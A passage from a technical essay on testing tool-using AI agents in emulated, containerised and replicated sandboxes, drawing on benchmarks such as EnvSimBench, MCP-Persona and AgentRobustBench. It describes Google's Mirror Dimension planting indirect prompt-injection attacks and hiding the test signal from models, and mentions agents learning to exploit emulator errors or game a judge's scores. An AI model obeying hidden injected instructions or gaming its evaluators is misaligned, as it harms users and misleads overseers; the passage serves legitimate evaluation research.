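| Call fails | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
| Call succeeds, no change | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
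| 1–2 changes | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 changes | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 changes | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The lowest reply scores mostly reflect formatting, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 often returned a bare message where the tool returns a structured one. The state scores are more worrying because the models miss most of the real changes, though they almost never invent one. Extended reasoning helped little. The models matched the state in 19% to 25% of state-changing samples with it, compared with 10% to 23% without it.

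An emulator can therefore look reliable if its tools mostly read data. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* that read-only tools make up more than 75% of the tools in three widely used training sets. The retailer's agent mainly closes accounts and pays refunds, so the lower rows of the table are more relevant to it.

Difficulty depends on the kinds of changes as well as their number. Models did well on some calls with many similar changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, but badly when the changes differed in kind. On a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes, the state match was 53% to 81% for one change, 22% to 39% for two and 1% to 6% for five. Closing an account could easily involve five changes, if the program sets a status, records a time, clears the balance, deletes the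 card and adds a line to a log.

Exact matching is a harsh standard because some values depend on the clock. In one sample with five changes, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields and failed only because its timestamp was 34 seconds off, an error few testers would care about. However, for the six models that EnvSimBench analyses in this way, clock-dependent values appear in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes. Even if all the failures with clock-dependent values counted as successes, the models would still get 58% to 70% of the samples with three or more changes wrong.

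Many of the remaining errors are substantive. When a call should have created a new record, models that got the state wrong usually left the record out. Models also applied rules that were not in the code. In one sample, a user submits three wildlife observations made about 12 days apart, and the program accepts them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute, and three other models rejected valid latitudes. In another sample, the state in the prompt listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the user had already completed it. When an emulator wrongly refuses a call, the agent may look incompetent, or it may look cautious because it gave up on a harmful action that the real tool would have carried out.

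A model can also give a correct reply when it has the state wrong. After three or more changes, four of the seven models replied correctly in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. Neither the agent nor a judge reading the replies would notice the error until a later call depended on the wrong value.

A four-billion-parameter model trained for this task on other environments reached an overall state match of 45.3%, slightly above the best general model's 42.3%. When there were five changes, it was right only 2% of the time.

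Each sample starts from the true state, so EnvSimBench does not measure how errors build up over successive calls. If an emulator got 81% of single changes right, and errors were independent and never repaired, the state would be entirely correct after ten such calls about 12% of the time. The models also had the tool's code, so an emulator working only from documentation probably makes more errors per call than these figures suggest.

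### Learned world models in robotics

Roboticists also replace equations with learned world models, which are networks trained on recordings of a robot to predict what will happen after an action, sometimes as a future camera image. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates such models by how closely they resemble the real environment in appearance and in how they change over time. Like an emulator, a world model bases each prediction on earlier ones, so a small error can grow. A policy trained in a world model can also learn to exploit the model's errors.

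The main difference is that a robot's world model learns from the system it imitates, while the emulator of the retailer's payment service draws on what people have written about payment services in general and may never have processed one of the provider's real replies. Engineers can check the world model on recordings they held back from training, as Hwangbo and colleagues did with their motor network. The retailer would need a collection of the provider's real replies to check its emulated service the same way.

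A language model can use its general knowledge to write a sensible reply for an account under a court order, whereas a world model trained on a year of ordinary refunds would have no basis for predicting what happens to that account. But the language model's replies are just as fluent when it lacks the relevant knowledge, so their style doesn't show whether they are accurate.

### Errors shared by emulator and judge

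The judge bases its verdict on a history that the emulator wrote. If the emulator reports a refund that the real service would have refused, the judge has no independent record, such as a bank statement, to check it against. A careful judge may detect a contradiction between two replies, but it can't detect a false reply that is consistent with the rest of the history.

A judge is more likely to miss the emulator's errors if the two models were trained similarly. Suppose both predict that payment services ignore repeated refund requests. When the agent requests the same refund twice, the emulator returns "already refunded" and the judge flags no harm. If the real provider pays twice, the agent passes the test but loses money in deployment. Suppose also that 10% of emulated replies contain an important error. A judge that independently catches 80% of these errors leaves 2% of replies with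 an undetected error. If half of the errors come from a false assumption that both models share, and the judge catches none of those, the figure rises to 6%.

EnvSimBench provides indirect evidence that different models produce the same errors about how tools behave. When a user returned a piece of equipment, four models from four companies gave it the same plausible status, which appeared nowhere in the tool's code. Using a judge model from another company would not have helped with that error.

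Judges also make the same kind of mistakes as emulators. Saban and colleagues had six people and a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rate how well correct responses fitted their histories. The model gave low ratings to nine responses that all six people rated as perfect. In five cases, it recalculated a value from the history and got a value that differed from the executed result. In the other four, it predicted behaviour that the environment did not show.

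The judge is more accurate when its instructions describe the risk. Lin and Milani Fard tested GPT-3.5, now an old model, on 162 records of agent behaviour. It classified 54.9% correctly without a description of the risk and 75.3% with one written by a human. If a language model writes the description, any hazard that model cannot identify will be missing from the judge's instructions, and probably from the emulated scenario.

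Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, go furthest in combining the roles, using a single eight-billion-parameter model to write the tasks, play the user, emulate the tools and judge the result. They use it for training and measure the trained agents on separate benchmarks. One agent's score on multi-turn tasks rose from 0 to 7.88 out of 100. A score from the model's own judge would have been much weaker evidence, because an agent can learn to get high scores from a judge without learning to use real tools.

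*Implicit Intelligence* withholds the scoring rules from the emulator so that it cannot shape its replies to produce a particular verdict. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove assumptions that the emulator and the judge acquired in training.

### Plausibility and accuracy

Defenders of emulation can reply that a safety test often does not need accurate tools, as long as the scenario is believable and the agent makes its own choice. If an agent reads that a court has ordered the retailer to preserve an account's records and erases them anyway, the retailer has learned something important about the agent, even if the real database would have worded the notice differently.

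Tang and colleagues make a similar case for training, where they ask only for "reasonable and consistent" replies. An agent learning to use a weather service has to choose the right tool, supply the right city and date, and read the answer correctly, but the reported weather doesn't have to be real. The argument is persuasive for tools that only read data, but if a tool changes something, consistent replies require an accurate record of every earlier change. The models in EnvSimBench and GlobeBench fail most often at keeping that record.

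Methods of scoring emulators differ in whether they measure plausibility or accuracy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes a "Web Turing Score", which measures plausibility by having a language model try to tell real environments from synthetic ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares each simulated reply with the real tool's reply and penalises facts that the real one does not contain. This measures accuracy, but only where someone has recorded the real reply.

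Even a plausible scenario can mislead if the agent's bad action was a reasonable response to an impossible situation. The careful agent that paid account 4471 twice was reacting to a balance that could not exist. *Breaking Agents* (2024) notes that live tools may also have safeguards that the emulator lacks. An action that causes harm in emulation may therefore cause none in reality. The agent's willingness to take the action still matters, because the next tool may not have the same safeguard.

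Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures reported by ToolEmu to be real-world risks, according to Li and colleagues, who call the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate. That 31.2% is the share of reported failures that reviewers rejected, and it does not measure how many failures ToolEmu missed. *AgentGuard* (2025) objects that some of ToolEmu's tools do not exist and that its validation relies on human votes rather than on running real tools. The 68.8% therefore measures the share of reported failures that people found believable.

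False alarms of this sort take up reviewers' time, but a developer can investigate each one. A test that finds no failures is harder to follow up. If the retailer's agent complies with every emulated court order, the retailer learns that the agent respects clearly worded notices, but not whether the retailer's own database would show the agent such notices or whether they are only in a lawyer's inbox.

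## Containers and replicas of real services

An emulator that stores account 4471 only as text can report a refund to a card that has already been deleted. If the retailer instead runs its own database program in a container, the program stores the account and applies its own rules. After the agent closes the account, a search for the card finds nothing, even sixty calls later.

### What a container reproduces

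A container image packages a program with the libraries and configuration files it needs. When testers start the program from the same image and data as in live use, it runs the same code to check commands, change files and report errors. Suppose the retailer uses PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, with a rule against deleting any account that still has orders. If the agent tries to delete such an account, PostgreSQL itself refuses and returns error code 23503, so testers don't have to predict the code. As with a replica service, testers can compare the stored data before and after a run.

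This exactness applies only to what is inside the container. In *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging evidence from test environments, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo point out that containers do not preserve outside services, remote models or hardware revisions, all of which can change between two runs of the same test. The amount of data also matters. A search that times out on a live table of 20 million orders may finish instantly on a sample of 2,000.

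### What testers have to replace

The retailer needs either a substitute for the payment provider or a live connection to it. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025) use both approaches in *ToolSandbox* to test a phone assistant with 34 tools. They wrote tools in Python where they could, and the rest, such as a stock search, call live web services. The Python tools share a set of phone settings. Sending a message fails while mobile service is off, and the agent cannot switch the service on while the phone is in low-battery mode, so it has to work out the right order of steps from the errors. The stock search returns real prices, but they may differ the next time someone runs the test.

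Testers also have to simulate people. In ToolSandbox, a language model plays the person who gives the agent its task. At first this simulated user made up information in 12.4% of conversations and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. When Lu and colleagues specified what it should and should not know and added example dialogues, the rates fell to about 7% and 0.8%. Although the database in the container can handle two users at once, the retailer would also need to simulate people who never talk to the agent, such as a customer who logs in and spends a balance just before the agent refunds it.

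Testers can easily overlook the container's clock. Suppose the retailer copies its tables in March and runs the test in October, and the container uses the host machine's time. An account last used 21 months before the copy now appears to have been idle for 28 months, so the agent closes it, although its owner may have logged in during the summer. Testers can set the clock back to March, but any security certificate issued since then will appear not yet valid, and secure connections that rely on it will fail.

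A replica of the payment service has no quotas unless a programmer adds them. It might accept 20,000 refunds in an hour, while the real provider accepts 2,000 a day. The same refunds would take ten days with the real provider, and some owners would start using their accounts again during that time. An agent that listed the dormant accounts on the first day would be working from an outdated list by the tenth.

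The sandbox also needs substitute credentials, because a test with the retailer's real payment key could move real money. But a test key often has different permissions. If the real key also allows changes to the bank account that receives the retailer's income, a sandbox with a refund-only key cannot show whether the agent would misuse that permission.

### Hardware-in-the-loop testing

Engineers who build vehicles and industrial equipment also combine real and simulated parts. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect a real controller, sensor or circuit board to a simulator that computes its surroundings in real time. A brake controller, for instance, receives simulated wheel speeds and sends its commands back to the simulator. According to Singh and colleagues, this exposes late responses and other timing faults that do not appear in software-in-the-loop testing, an earlier stage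 in which the control software runs without its hardware.

A container, like a hardware rig, reveals faults where real parts meet. A brake controller that takes speed in kilometres per hour will misbehave on the rig if it receives metres per second. If a retailer's database stores amounts in cents, an agent that enters 35 for a $35 refund will visibly refund 35 cents in a container. An emulator might accept the 35 because the amount looks sensible.

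The two methods also share a weakness, because a real component does not make the simulated parts accurate. Singh and colleagues warn that connecting a real controller to an unchecked simulation provides evidence about the controller's connections and timing, but not about its behaviour in the field. Similarly, a sandbox can combine a real database with an inaccurate invented payment service, and testers may trust the whole sandbox too much because part of it is real.

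Containerised tests resemble hardware-in-the-loop tests less closely in timing. A real brake controller keeps running while the simulator computes, so the simulator has to keep up. A container usually has no such deadline. If the agent spends 40 seconds choosing its next step, the database in the container stays unchanged, whereas a live database would have processed other people's orders in that time. Most containerised tests are therefore closer to software-in-the-loop testing, in which production software runs against simulated surroundings.

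Containers and hardware rigs also differ in which part is real. On a hardware rig, the real part is normally the one being tested. The retailer is testing the agent, which is the same in every kind of sandbox, and the container makes part of the agent's surroundings real. Engineers can make the simulated part of a rig accurate by measuring the machine it stands in for. The retailer cannot inspect its payment provider's servers, so it can either build a plausible imitation or record how the real service responds. Google's Chrome team built imitations of websites, while MCP-Persona uses recorded responses from office and social media tools.

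### Mirror Dimension

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a closed imitation of the web for testing auto browse, a Chrome feature in which an agent visits websites, scrolls and fills in forms for the user. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are building replicas of popular sites to train agents.

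In Mirror Dimension, the agent goes to an ordinary address such as www.youtube.com, partly because an obvious test address could reveal the test. The request then takes the following route:

1. The agent's copy of Chrome runs inside gVisor, software that isolates programs from the host machine.
2. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the internet and sends it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real site.
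3. The proxy creates a security certificate for the requested address. Chrome accepts it because the engineers have installed their own certificate authority in this copy of the browser.
4. The proxy returns a generated site, and Chrome displays it under the real address.

Without the third step, Chrome would block the page, since intercepting a connection in this way is exactly what an attacker would do.

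Language models build the sites. A person describes what a user should be able to do, such as buy a product. A research agent turns this into a specification, which for a shop might include product filters, a cart that keeps its contents, discount codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then test the site through Chrome's developer tools, which let them click, type and examine screenshots. They check that forms reject invalid entries, that the page labels used by screen readers work, that the code runs without errors and that layouts fit different screens. The builder fixes the faults they find, and the critics check again because a fix sometimes causes a new fault.

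The finished sites are programs that keep their own state, so the contents of a cart do not depend on a language model's memory. Google also requires every run to start from the same clean state. Otherwise, if one agent left a shirt in the cart, the next agent's result would partly reflect the first agent's behaviour.

The critics' checks can show that a site works, but not that it behaves like the site it imitates. A generated shop could pass every check and still refund a shipped order when the real shop would require the customer to return the goods first. The builder and the critics may also make the same mistake about how shops work, as an emulator and its judge can.

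Google mainly uses the system to test safeguards against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in web content to make an agent do something its user never asked for. Because the engineers control the server, they can put such instructions in text, images or screen-reader labels at any step of a task. Mediasat reports that the engineers first used a code in the page address to select the attack. Models often noticed the code, so the engineers moved it to a request header, which the page does not display.

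An engineer working by hand can write and test a few dozen attacks a day. According to Mediasat, the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants a day for each engineer. But a thousand rewordings of one trick may reveal less than twenty different tricks would. Singh and colleagues warn that generated scenarios in general can be numerous and still come from a narrow range.

A replica may not need to be very accurate to test whether an agent obeys hidden instructions. If a product review contains a hidden order to email the user's address to a stranger, and the agent obeys, the agent has a weakness even if the replica's refund rules are wrong. Accuracy matters much more if a retailer wants to know whether its agent can issue 20,000 refunds correctly through the payment provider's website.

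### MCP-Persona

*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) imitates tools that work with personal accounts, including Slack, Instagram, Notion and Lark, an office platform with chat and calendars. Testing agents on the real tools would require private accounts. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software.

The team therefore set up test accounts and recorded how the real tools respond. People wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to make them invalid, using values of the wrong type, missing fields, numbers out of range or settings that contradict each other. The researchers ran all of these calls on the live services. A second model then removed the calls that failed for unexpected reasons and kept those that returned a proper error message. This filtering makes the collection cleaner, but it also removes the outages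 and other general faults that an agent will sometimes face in live use.

From these recordings, a language model writes a Python program for each tool. The program has the form

```
f_t : (C_current, x) → (C_new, y)
```

where x is the call, y the reply, and C_current and C_new the stored data before and after it. The data form a tree, so a Lark user has calendars and each calendar has events. Before adding an event, the program can check that the calendar exists.

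To measure accuracy, the researchers took 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, half of which had succeeded on the live service and half of which had failed. Before replaying each call, they used the recording to reconstruct the data that must have existed at the time and loaded it into the copy. Without this data, a copy with correct code could fail because it lacked the calendar that the call mentioned. They compared the result with a baseline built from the tools' documentation alone.

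| Measure | Copy built from recordings | Documentation only |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls that also succeeded in the copy | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Failed calls that also failed in the copy | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 58% |
| Text similarity of replies, on four measures | 0.74–0.87 | 0.21–0.32 |

The baseline wrongly rejected 13 of the 25 good calls, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its applying rules that the real tools do not have. It also accepted eight calls that the real service had refused. Wrongly accepting a call could mislead a tester in one of the benchmark's tasks, where the agent has to schedule a meeting hosted by a colleague, Zhao. The calendar tool needs Zhao's internal user ID, which the agent can look up from her phone number. Weaker agents often skip the lookup and put the phone number in the ID field. A copy that accepted the phone number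 would pass an agent that fails on the real service.

The improvement over the baseline is too large to be due to chance, but 50 calls is a small sample for 14 tools. With 47 matches out of 50, the true rate of agreement could be between 84% and 98%. The figures apply only to Lark. A repeat of the test should use recordings that were not used to write the code, because otherwise a copy could score well by reproducing the examples it was built from.

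Rebuilding the data before every call isolates errors in the program's logic but, as in EnvSimBench, does not measure how errors build up over a task. If errors were independent, 94% agreement per call would mean agreement on all calls in a ten-call task only about 54% of the time. The reconstruction is also limited to what the recording reveals. If Lark refused a call because of an administrator's setting that appears in no reply, the researchers could not restore that setting.

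Text similarity is weaker evidence than agreement on success and failure because it compares only the words and phrases in two replies. "Refund of $35 accepted for account 4471" and "Refund of $350 accepted for account 4471" share six of their seven words, but the refunds differ by $315. Harmless differences, such as a different randomly generated message ID, also lower the score. Comparing replies cannot show whether the copy saved the right change to its data, so testers would need to read the data back from both systems after each call.

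### Measuring a sandbox

Singh and colleagues propose 15 dimensions for describing a test environment and treat five of them as core. The right-hand column applies these five to the retailer.

| Dimension | Meaning | Possible weakness in the retailer's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How well the sandbox matches the live system in the respects that matter to the claim | Every refund settles at once, although 30% stay pending in live use |
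| Controllability | How freely testers can set up situations, faults and attacks | Testers cannot interrupt the payment service halfway through a refund |
| Observability | How much testers can record, including hidden state | The log contains the agent's calls but not the stored balances |
| Containment | How well the sandbox limits harm if something goes wrong | The container can send email to real customers |
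| Reproducibility | How exactly testers can repeat a run | Someone updates the payment replica between two runs |

The framework grades each dimension as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. For example, Mirror Dimension gives testers much control over attacks, but its critics' checks are only weak evidence that a generated shop has the real shop's refund rules. MCP-Persona measured fidelity for Lark, but no recorded data supports how its programs behave in situations that the test accounts never produced.

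To combine the grades, Singh and colleagues use a weakest-link rule:

```
E(D) = min over d in Rel(D) of e(d)
```

D is a claim about live use, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate that claim, e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and E(D) is the support for the claim. They apply the rule to the claim that an agent with high scores in ToolSandbox and WebArena, a set of imitation websites, can safely act on a user's real accounts. They grade this evidence as strong for observability and reproducibility, weak for containment, and absent for consequences on real accounts. The claim therefore gets no support, however well the agent performs. Their strong grade for reproducibility seems generous because some ToolSandbox tools call live services.

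More realistic equipment does not necessarily lead to a better assessment. Singh and colleagues also examine a water-treatment testbed with real controllers, sensors and actuators. They rate it strong on six dimensions, but it only weakly supports the claim that an attack detector tested there will protect other plants, because it represents one plant and a fixed set of attacks.

The rule helps prevent several good grades from making up for a fatal gap, but its result depends heavily on which dimensions someone considers necessary. Published safety standards limit that choice for cars and industrial systems. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard yet exists for tool-using agents, so two careful analysts could reach different verdicts. They also assigned the grades themselves, without an independent panel.

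### When one improvement costs another

Improving one dimension can make another worse. Singh and colleagues give the example of a digital twin, a model that receives data from the real system it represents. The data make the real system easier to observe, but the connection gives attackers another way in. If the retailer streamed its live tables into the sandbox, testers would have current accounts, including the two disputed estates. The agent would also have access to real customers' details, and if the connection worked in both directions, closing an account in the sandbox could close a live one.

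Connecting the sandbox to the real payment provider involves a similar tradeoff. Suppose the retailer creates 100 test accounts with $1 in each and has the agent refund them through the live service. Fidelity improves because some refunds stay pending, as they do in normal use. But containment gets worse, because an agent that repeats pending refunds pays out real money. Testers also lose control, since they cannot make the provider fail at a chosen moment.

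Results are also harder to reproduce. If each refund has an independent 30% chance of staying pending, two runs of 100 refunds will typically differ by about five pending refunds. A new version of the agent could then look better than the old one only because fewer of its refunds stayed pending. A replica can give both versions the same 30 pending refunds, so any difference in how the versions handle those refunds comes from the agents.

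The retailer could record the provider's replies once and replay them to each version of the agent. This makes the tests reproducible again and moves no money, but the recording covers only the calls the first version made. If a new version waits an hour and checks a refund's status, which the first version never did, the recording has no reply to return, so a programmer or a language model has to supply one.

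## Domain randomisation applied to tools

A developer who cannot predict a live service's replies can at least vary the sandbox's replies, much as roboticists vary friction and mass during training. Liu and colleagues recommend this as part of their case for borrowing methods from robotics. They sort the differences between testing and live use into four gaps:

| Gap | In robotics | For an agent with tools | Proposed test |
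|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, delayed or incomplete sensor readings | Typing errors, paraphrases, other languages | Change the text but not the correct action |
| Action | Motors carry out commands late or inexactly | Several tools with similar functions or the same name | Add misleading tools to the list |
| Transition | Real objects move differently from simulated ones | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete replies | Return errors at chosen rates |
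| Reward | The simulated reward omits part of the real goal | Fees and delays that an accuracy score ignores | Add tools with misleading names or hidden fees |

The analogy is loose in places. In robotics, an action gap means a motor does something slightly different from what the policy commanded, but a software tool receives exactly the call the agent wrote. The difficulty for the agent is choosing the right tool from a confusing list. Success with randomised motors is therefore weak evidence that adding misleading tools will work.

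### Correct intent, wrong language

The paper's main example is an observation gap. Developers mostly test agents on English requests, but many users write in other languages, and tools often accept values only in English. Suppose a manager asks the retailer's agent in Chinese to close the dormant accounts in Germany. The agent picks the right search tool but enters the Chinese word for Germany. The search returns no matches, so the agent reports that there are no accounts to close.

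Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Luo and colleagues, who measured the share of wrong tool calls in four languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

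All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is much rarer online. Liu and colleagues' explanation for the errors is that models often copy values in the user's language into fields that require English. The result fits this explanation better than the idea that the models mainly failed to understand the requests.

Testers can close this gap with little effort by translating their test requests, as long as the sandbox applies the live tool's rules. A container with the retailer's own database would return no matches for the Chinese word, but an emulator might interpret the word and list the German accounts, which would hide the fault.

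### AgentRobustBench

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, put the proposal into practice. Two researchers, Hu and Wei, worked on both papers. The team took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. Each is a single-turn task, in which the model reads a request and a short list of tools and has to write the correct call. The researchers then altered the tasks in 22 ways, which produced 3,522 altered versions:

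- Four observation types add typing errors to the request or paraphrase the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions.
- Five of the six action types add a second tool with the same name as the correct one but with missing or wrong details. The sixth adds similar tools that do something else.
- Six reward types add information about cost or speed. In some, the user asks for the cheapest option, and a competing tool has a name ending in "_Budget" although its description lists a higher cost.
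- Six transition types make the first tool call return an error.

The transition tests work as follows:

1. The model receives the unaltered task and makes its first call.
2. The test software intercepts the call and returns a fixed error message.
3. The model responds to the message.
4. A scoring program looks only at this second response. A correct call earns full credit, even if it is identical to the first. A wrong call or a reply without a call earns nothing.

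Zhou and colleagues link each of the 22 types to a bug report from a software project or to a published study. They reread every report and replaced two that did not support the type they were linked to. They acknowledge that the evidence for four types is indirect.

Some of the documented faults were also harder to notice than the benchmark's versions of them. The timeout test is based on a report that LangChain, a framework for building agents, set no time limit by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool. In the benchmark, the agent promptly receives a message that the tool timed out. The malformed-reply test is based on a report of software that silently dropped a tool call, but in the benchmark the agent receives a plain-English description of the problem. A model that copes with these messages may still do badly when it receives none.

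### Uneven losses

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's o4-mini, which several newer generations have since replaced. Average accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points with observation changes, roughly 30 with transition errors and roughly 40 with reward changes. With action changes, it fell by 10 to 20 points for most models. Larger models were not consistently more robust. For example, Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points after transition errors, compared with 29.3 for Qwen3-8B.

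These averages depend heavily on which variants the researchers chose. The observation tests include no foreign languages, although switching from English to Chinese raised error rates by 15 to 41 points in the experiments that Liu and colleagues cite. Typing errors in these tests lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, but the average drop is smaller because it includes three milder kinds of paraphrase.

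The reward average has the opposite problem. In two of the six variants, the researchers add a tool with an abbreviated name and count it as the only correct answer. When asked for the capital of Brazil, for example, a model has to call cou_info.cap and gets no credit for the original tool, country_info.capital. O4-mini lost about 60 points on these two variants and 10 to 16 on each of the other four. Without the two abbreviation variants, the average loss over all models would be about 31 points instead of roughly 40. The reward tests also use fewer tasks (116 per variant on average) than the baseline (199), so part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks.

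The transition losses vary just as much. The averages below are calculated from the accuracies Zhou and colleagues report for each model, and the last column shows the messages applied to a refund.

| Error message | Average loss | Loss for o4-mini | Sensible next step with a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 15 points | 9 points | Check whether the refund went through |
| Too many requests | 43 points | 64 points | Wait, then try again |
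| Invalid or expired credentials | 49 points | 61 points | Ask someone to renew them |
| Internal server error | 23 points | 10 points | Check whether the refund went through |
| Malformed reply | 14 points | 4 points | Check whether the refund went through |
| Reply in an unexpected format | 30 points | 19 points | Check whether the refund went through |

Error messages about too many requests and invalid credentials account for more than half of the average loss and three-quarters of o4-mini's. Repeating the call immediately after either error is usually pointless, yet a model gets full credit for doing so and zero for telling the user that its credentials have expired. Part of the 30-point loss therefore reflects reasonable behaviour.

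These losses are drops in accuracy from an orderly sandbox to a disorderly one. Zhou and colleagues call them a sim-to-real gap, but both scores come from simulation. The team ran no tests on live services, so its results cannot show whether the models that lose the least accuracy in the benchmark also fail least in use. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* lists environment fidelity among the properties that researchers have studied too little.

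The first call fails in every transition test, so the 30-point loss doesn't predict live performance either. If 1% of live calls failed in these ways, the same model would lose about 0.3 points on average.

### Training on altered tasks

Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method, ToolRL-DR, that applies domain randomisation to tool calls:

1. They start with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with three billion parameters, and with the public code and 4,000 training tasks of an earlier method called ToolRL.
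2. They replace the tasks with altered versions, spread evenly over the 16 observation, action and reward types. They leave out transition errors, which arise only when a tool runs.
3. The model writes four answers to each task.
4. A program gives each answer up to one point for its format and up to three for the correct tool and arguments.
5. The training algorithm compares the four scores and adjusts the model so that the better answers become more likely.
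6. After three passes through the data, the researchers use 79 held-out tasks to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

The algorithm in step 5 is group relative policy optimisation. It gives the i-th answer the weight

```
A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / ( sd(r) + δ )
```

where r_i is the answer's score, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the four answers, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the weights are about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. If all four answers get the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The model only writes calls during this training and never sees a tool respond to them.

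The next table compares the same three-billion-parameter model before and after different kinds of training. Losses are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy on clean tasks | Observation loss | Action loss | Reward loss | Transition loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for tools | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Clean tasks (ToolRL) | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Half clean, half altered | 65.8% | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
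| All altered (ToolRL-DR) | 64.3% | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Compared with training on clean tasks, ToolRL-DR reduced the reward loss by 26% and the transition loss by 27%, without reducing accuracy on clean tasks. The model's overall accuracy on altered tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, close to that of some tool-trained models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues call the improvement on transition errors their most surprising finding, because the training included no such errors. The half-altered version improved by almost the same amount, so the gains are unlikely to be due to a lucky training run.

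The 27% figure looks less impressive when compared with the untrained model in the first row. That model lost 23.7 points after transition errors. Training on clean tasks increased the loss, and training on altered tasks mostly avoided the increase. Accuracy after an error was 37.1% for the untrained model, 32.3% after clean training and 41.2% after ToolRL-DR. Randomisation did help, but much of the measured benefit comes from avoiding the extra loss caused by clean training.

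### More persistence, more wrong calls

Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. Across the six error tests, the model trained on clean tasks failed 808 of 1,194 times. It gave up in 380 of those cases, often suggesting that the user try again later, and made a wrong call in the other 428. After ToolRL-DR training, the model failed 702 times, giving up in about 240 cases and making a wrong call in about 462.

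This is a good trade-off if the tool looks up capital cities, but for an agent that pays refunds, 34 extra wrong calls could do more damage than giving up 140 times. Also, 46 of the 106 additional successes came after messages about too many requests or invalid credentials.

The tests also provide little evidence about how a persistent agent behaves when an error doesn't go away. Zhou and colleagues ran one such test on the model trained on clean tasks, returning the timeout message up to three times instead of once. The share of tasks it completed fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not report this test for ToolRL-DR, so it is unclear whether the method teaches a model when to stop.

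In another experiment, the team tested how much a model gains from training on the relevant kind of fault. Training on observation and action changes alone raised accuracy on reward changes from 18.8% to 23.0%. When the team added reward changes to a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%. Some robustness therefore carries over to an untrained kind of fault, but most of the benefit depends on someone anticipating the fault.

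### A range of friction and a list of faults

In domain randomisation, engineers look for the policy with the best average result over many versions of the simulator:

```
maximise over π:   E over ξ from p of  J_ξ(π)
```

Here ξ denotes the simulator's settings, p the probability distribution engineers draw them from, and J_ξ(π) the expected reward of policy π under those settings.

For friction, ξ is a single number. Engineers can measure it on a few floors, choose a range such as 0.3 to 1.2, and be fairly confident that the next floor's friction will fall within it. Nearby values usually produce similar behaviour, so trials at 0.5 and 0.7 help predict behaviour at 0.6.

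A few properties of a payment service, such as its response time, its error rate and the delay before a refund shows up in its records, are numbers that a developer can vary over a range. Other differences in behaviour are not numerical. For example, the provider might split a large refund into two payments, convert it into another currency, or hold it until an employee approves it. There is nothing halfway between these, and an agent that handles two of them correctly may still mishandle the third. If p gives a behaviour zero probability, it has no effect on the average, so the agent gets no practice with it.

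Services also change more abruptly than floors. A provider can introduce a new fraud check overnight, so a randomisation range that covered the service's replies last year may no longer cover them.

Robots also meet unexpected kinds of obstacle, as Spot did when it walked towards a glass wall. But the properties that engineers usually randomise, such as mass, friction and delay, affect nearly every step a robot takes. There is no similar reason to expect a list of 22 software faults to cover most of what a service does.

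The list is still useful because all the faults on it come from bug reports or published studies, and an agent trained on them may avoid repeating them. Zhou and colleagues name eight more documented problems that their benchmark does not test, including tools that report success without doing anything and tools that return outdated data. Neither list includes a call that takes effect but appears to have failed.

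### A refund paid twice

Suppose the owner of account 4471 once paid in $100 by card and has $35 left. The retailer's agent requests a refund of $35. The provider pays it, but its reply is lost and the agent receives a timeout message. The agent repeats the request, receives "refund accepted" and closes the account. The customer has now been refunded $70. The provider had no reason to refuse the second request, since the total was still less than the original payment.

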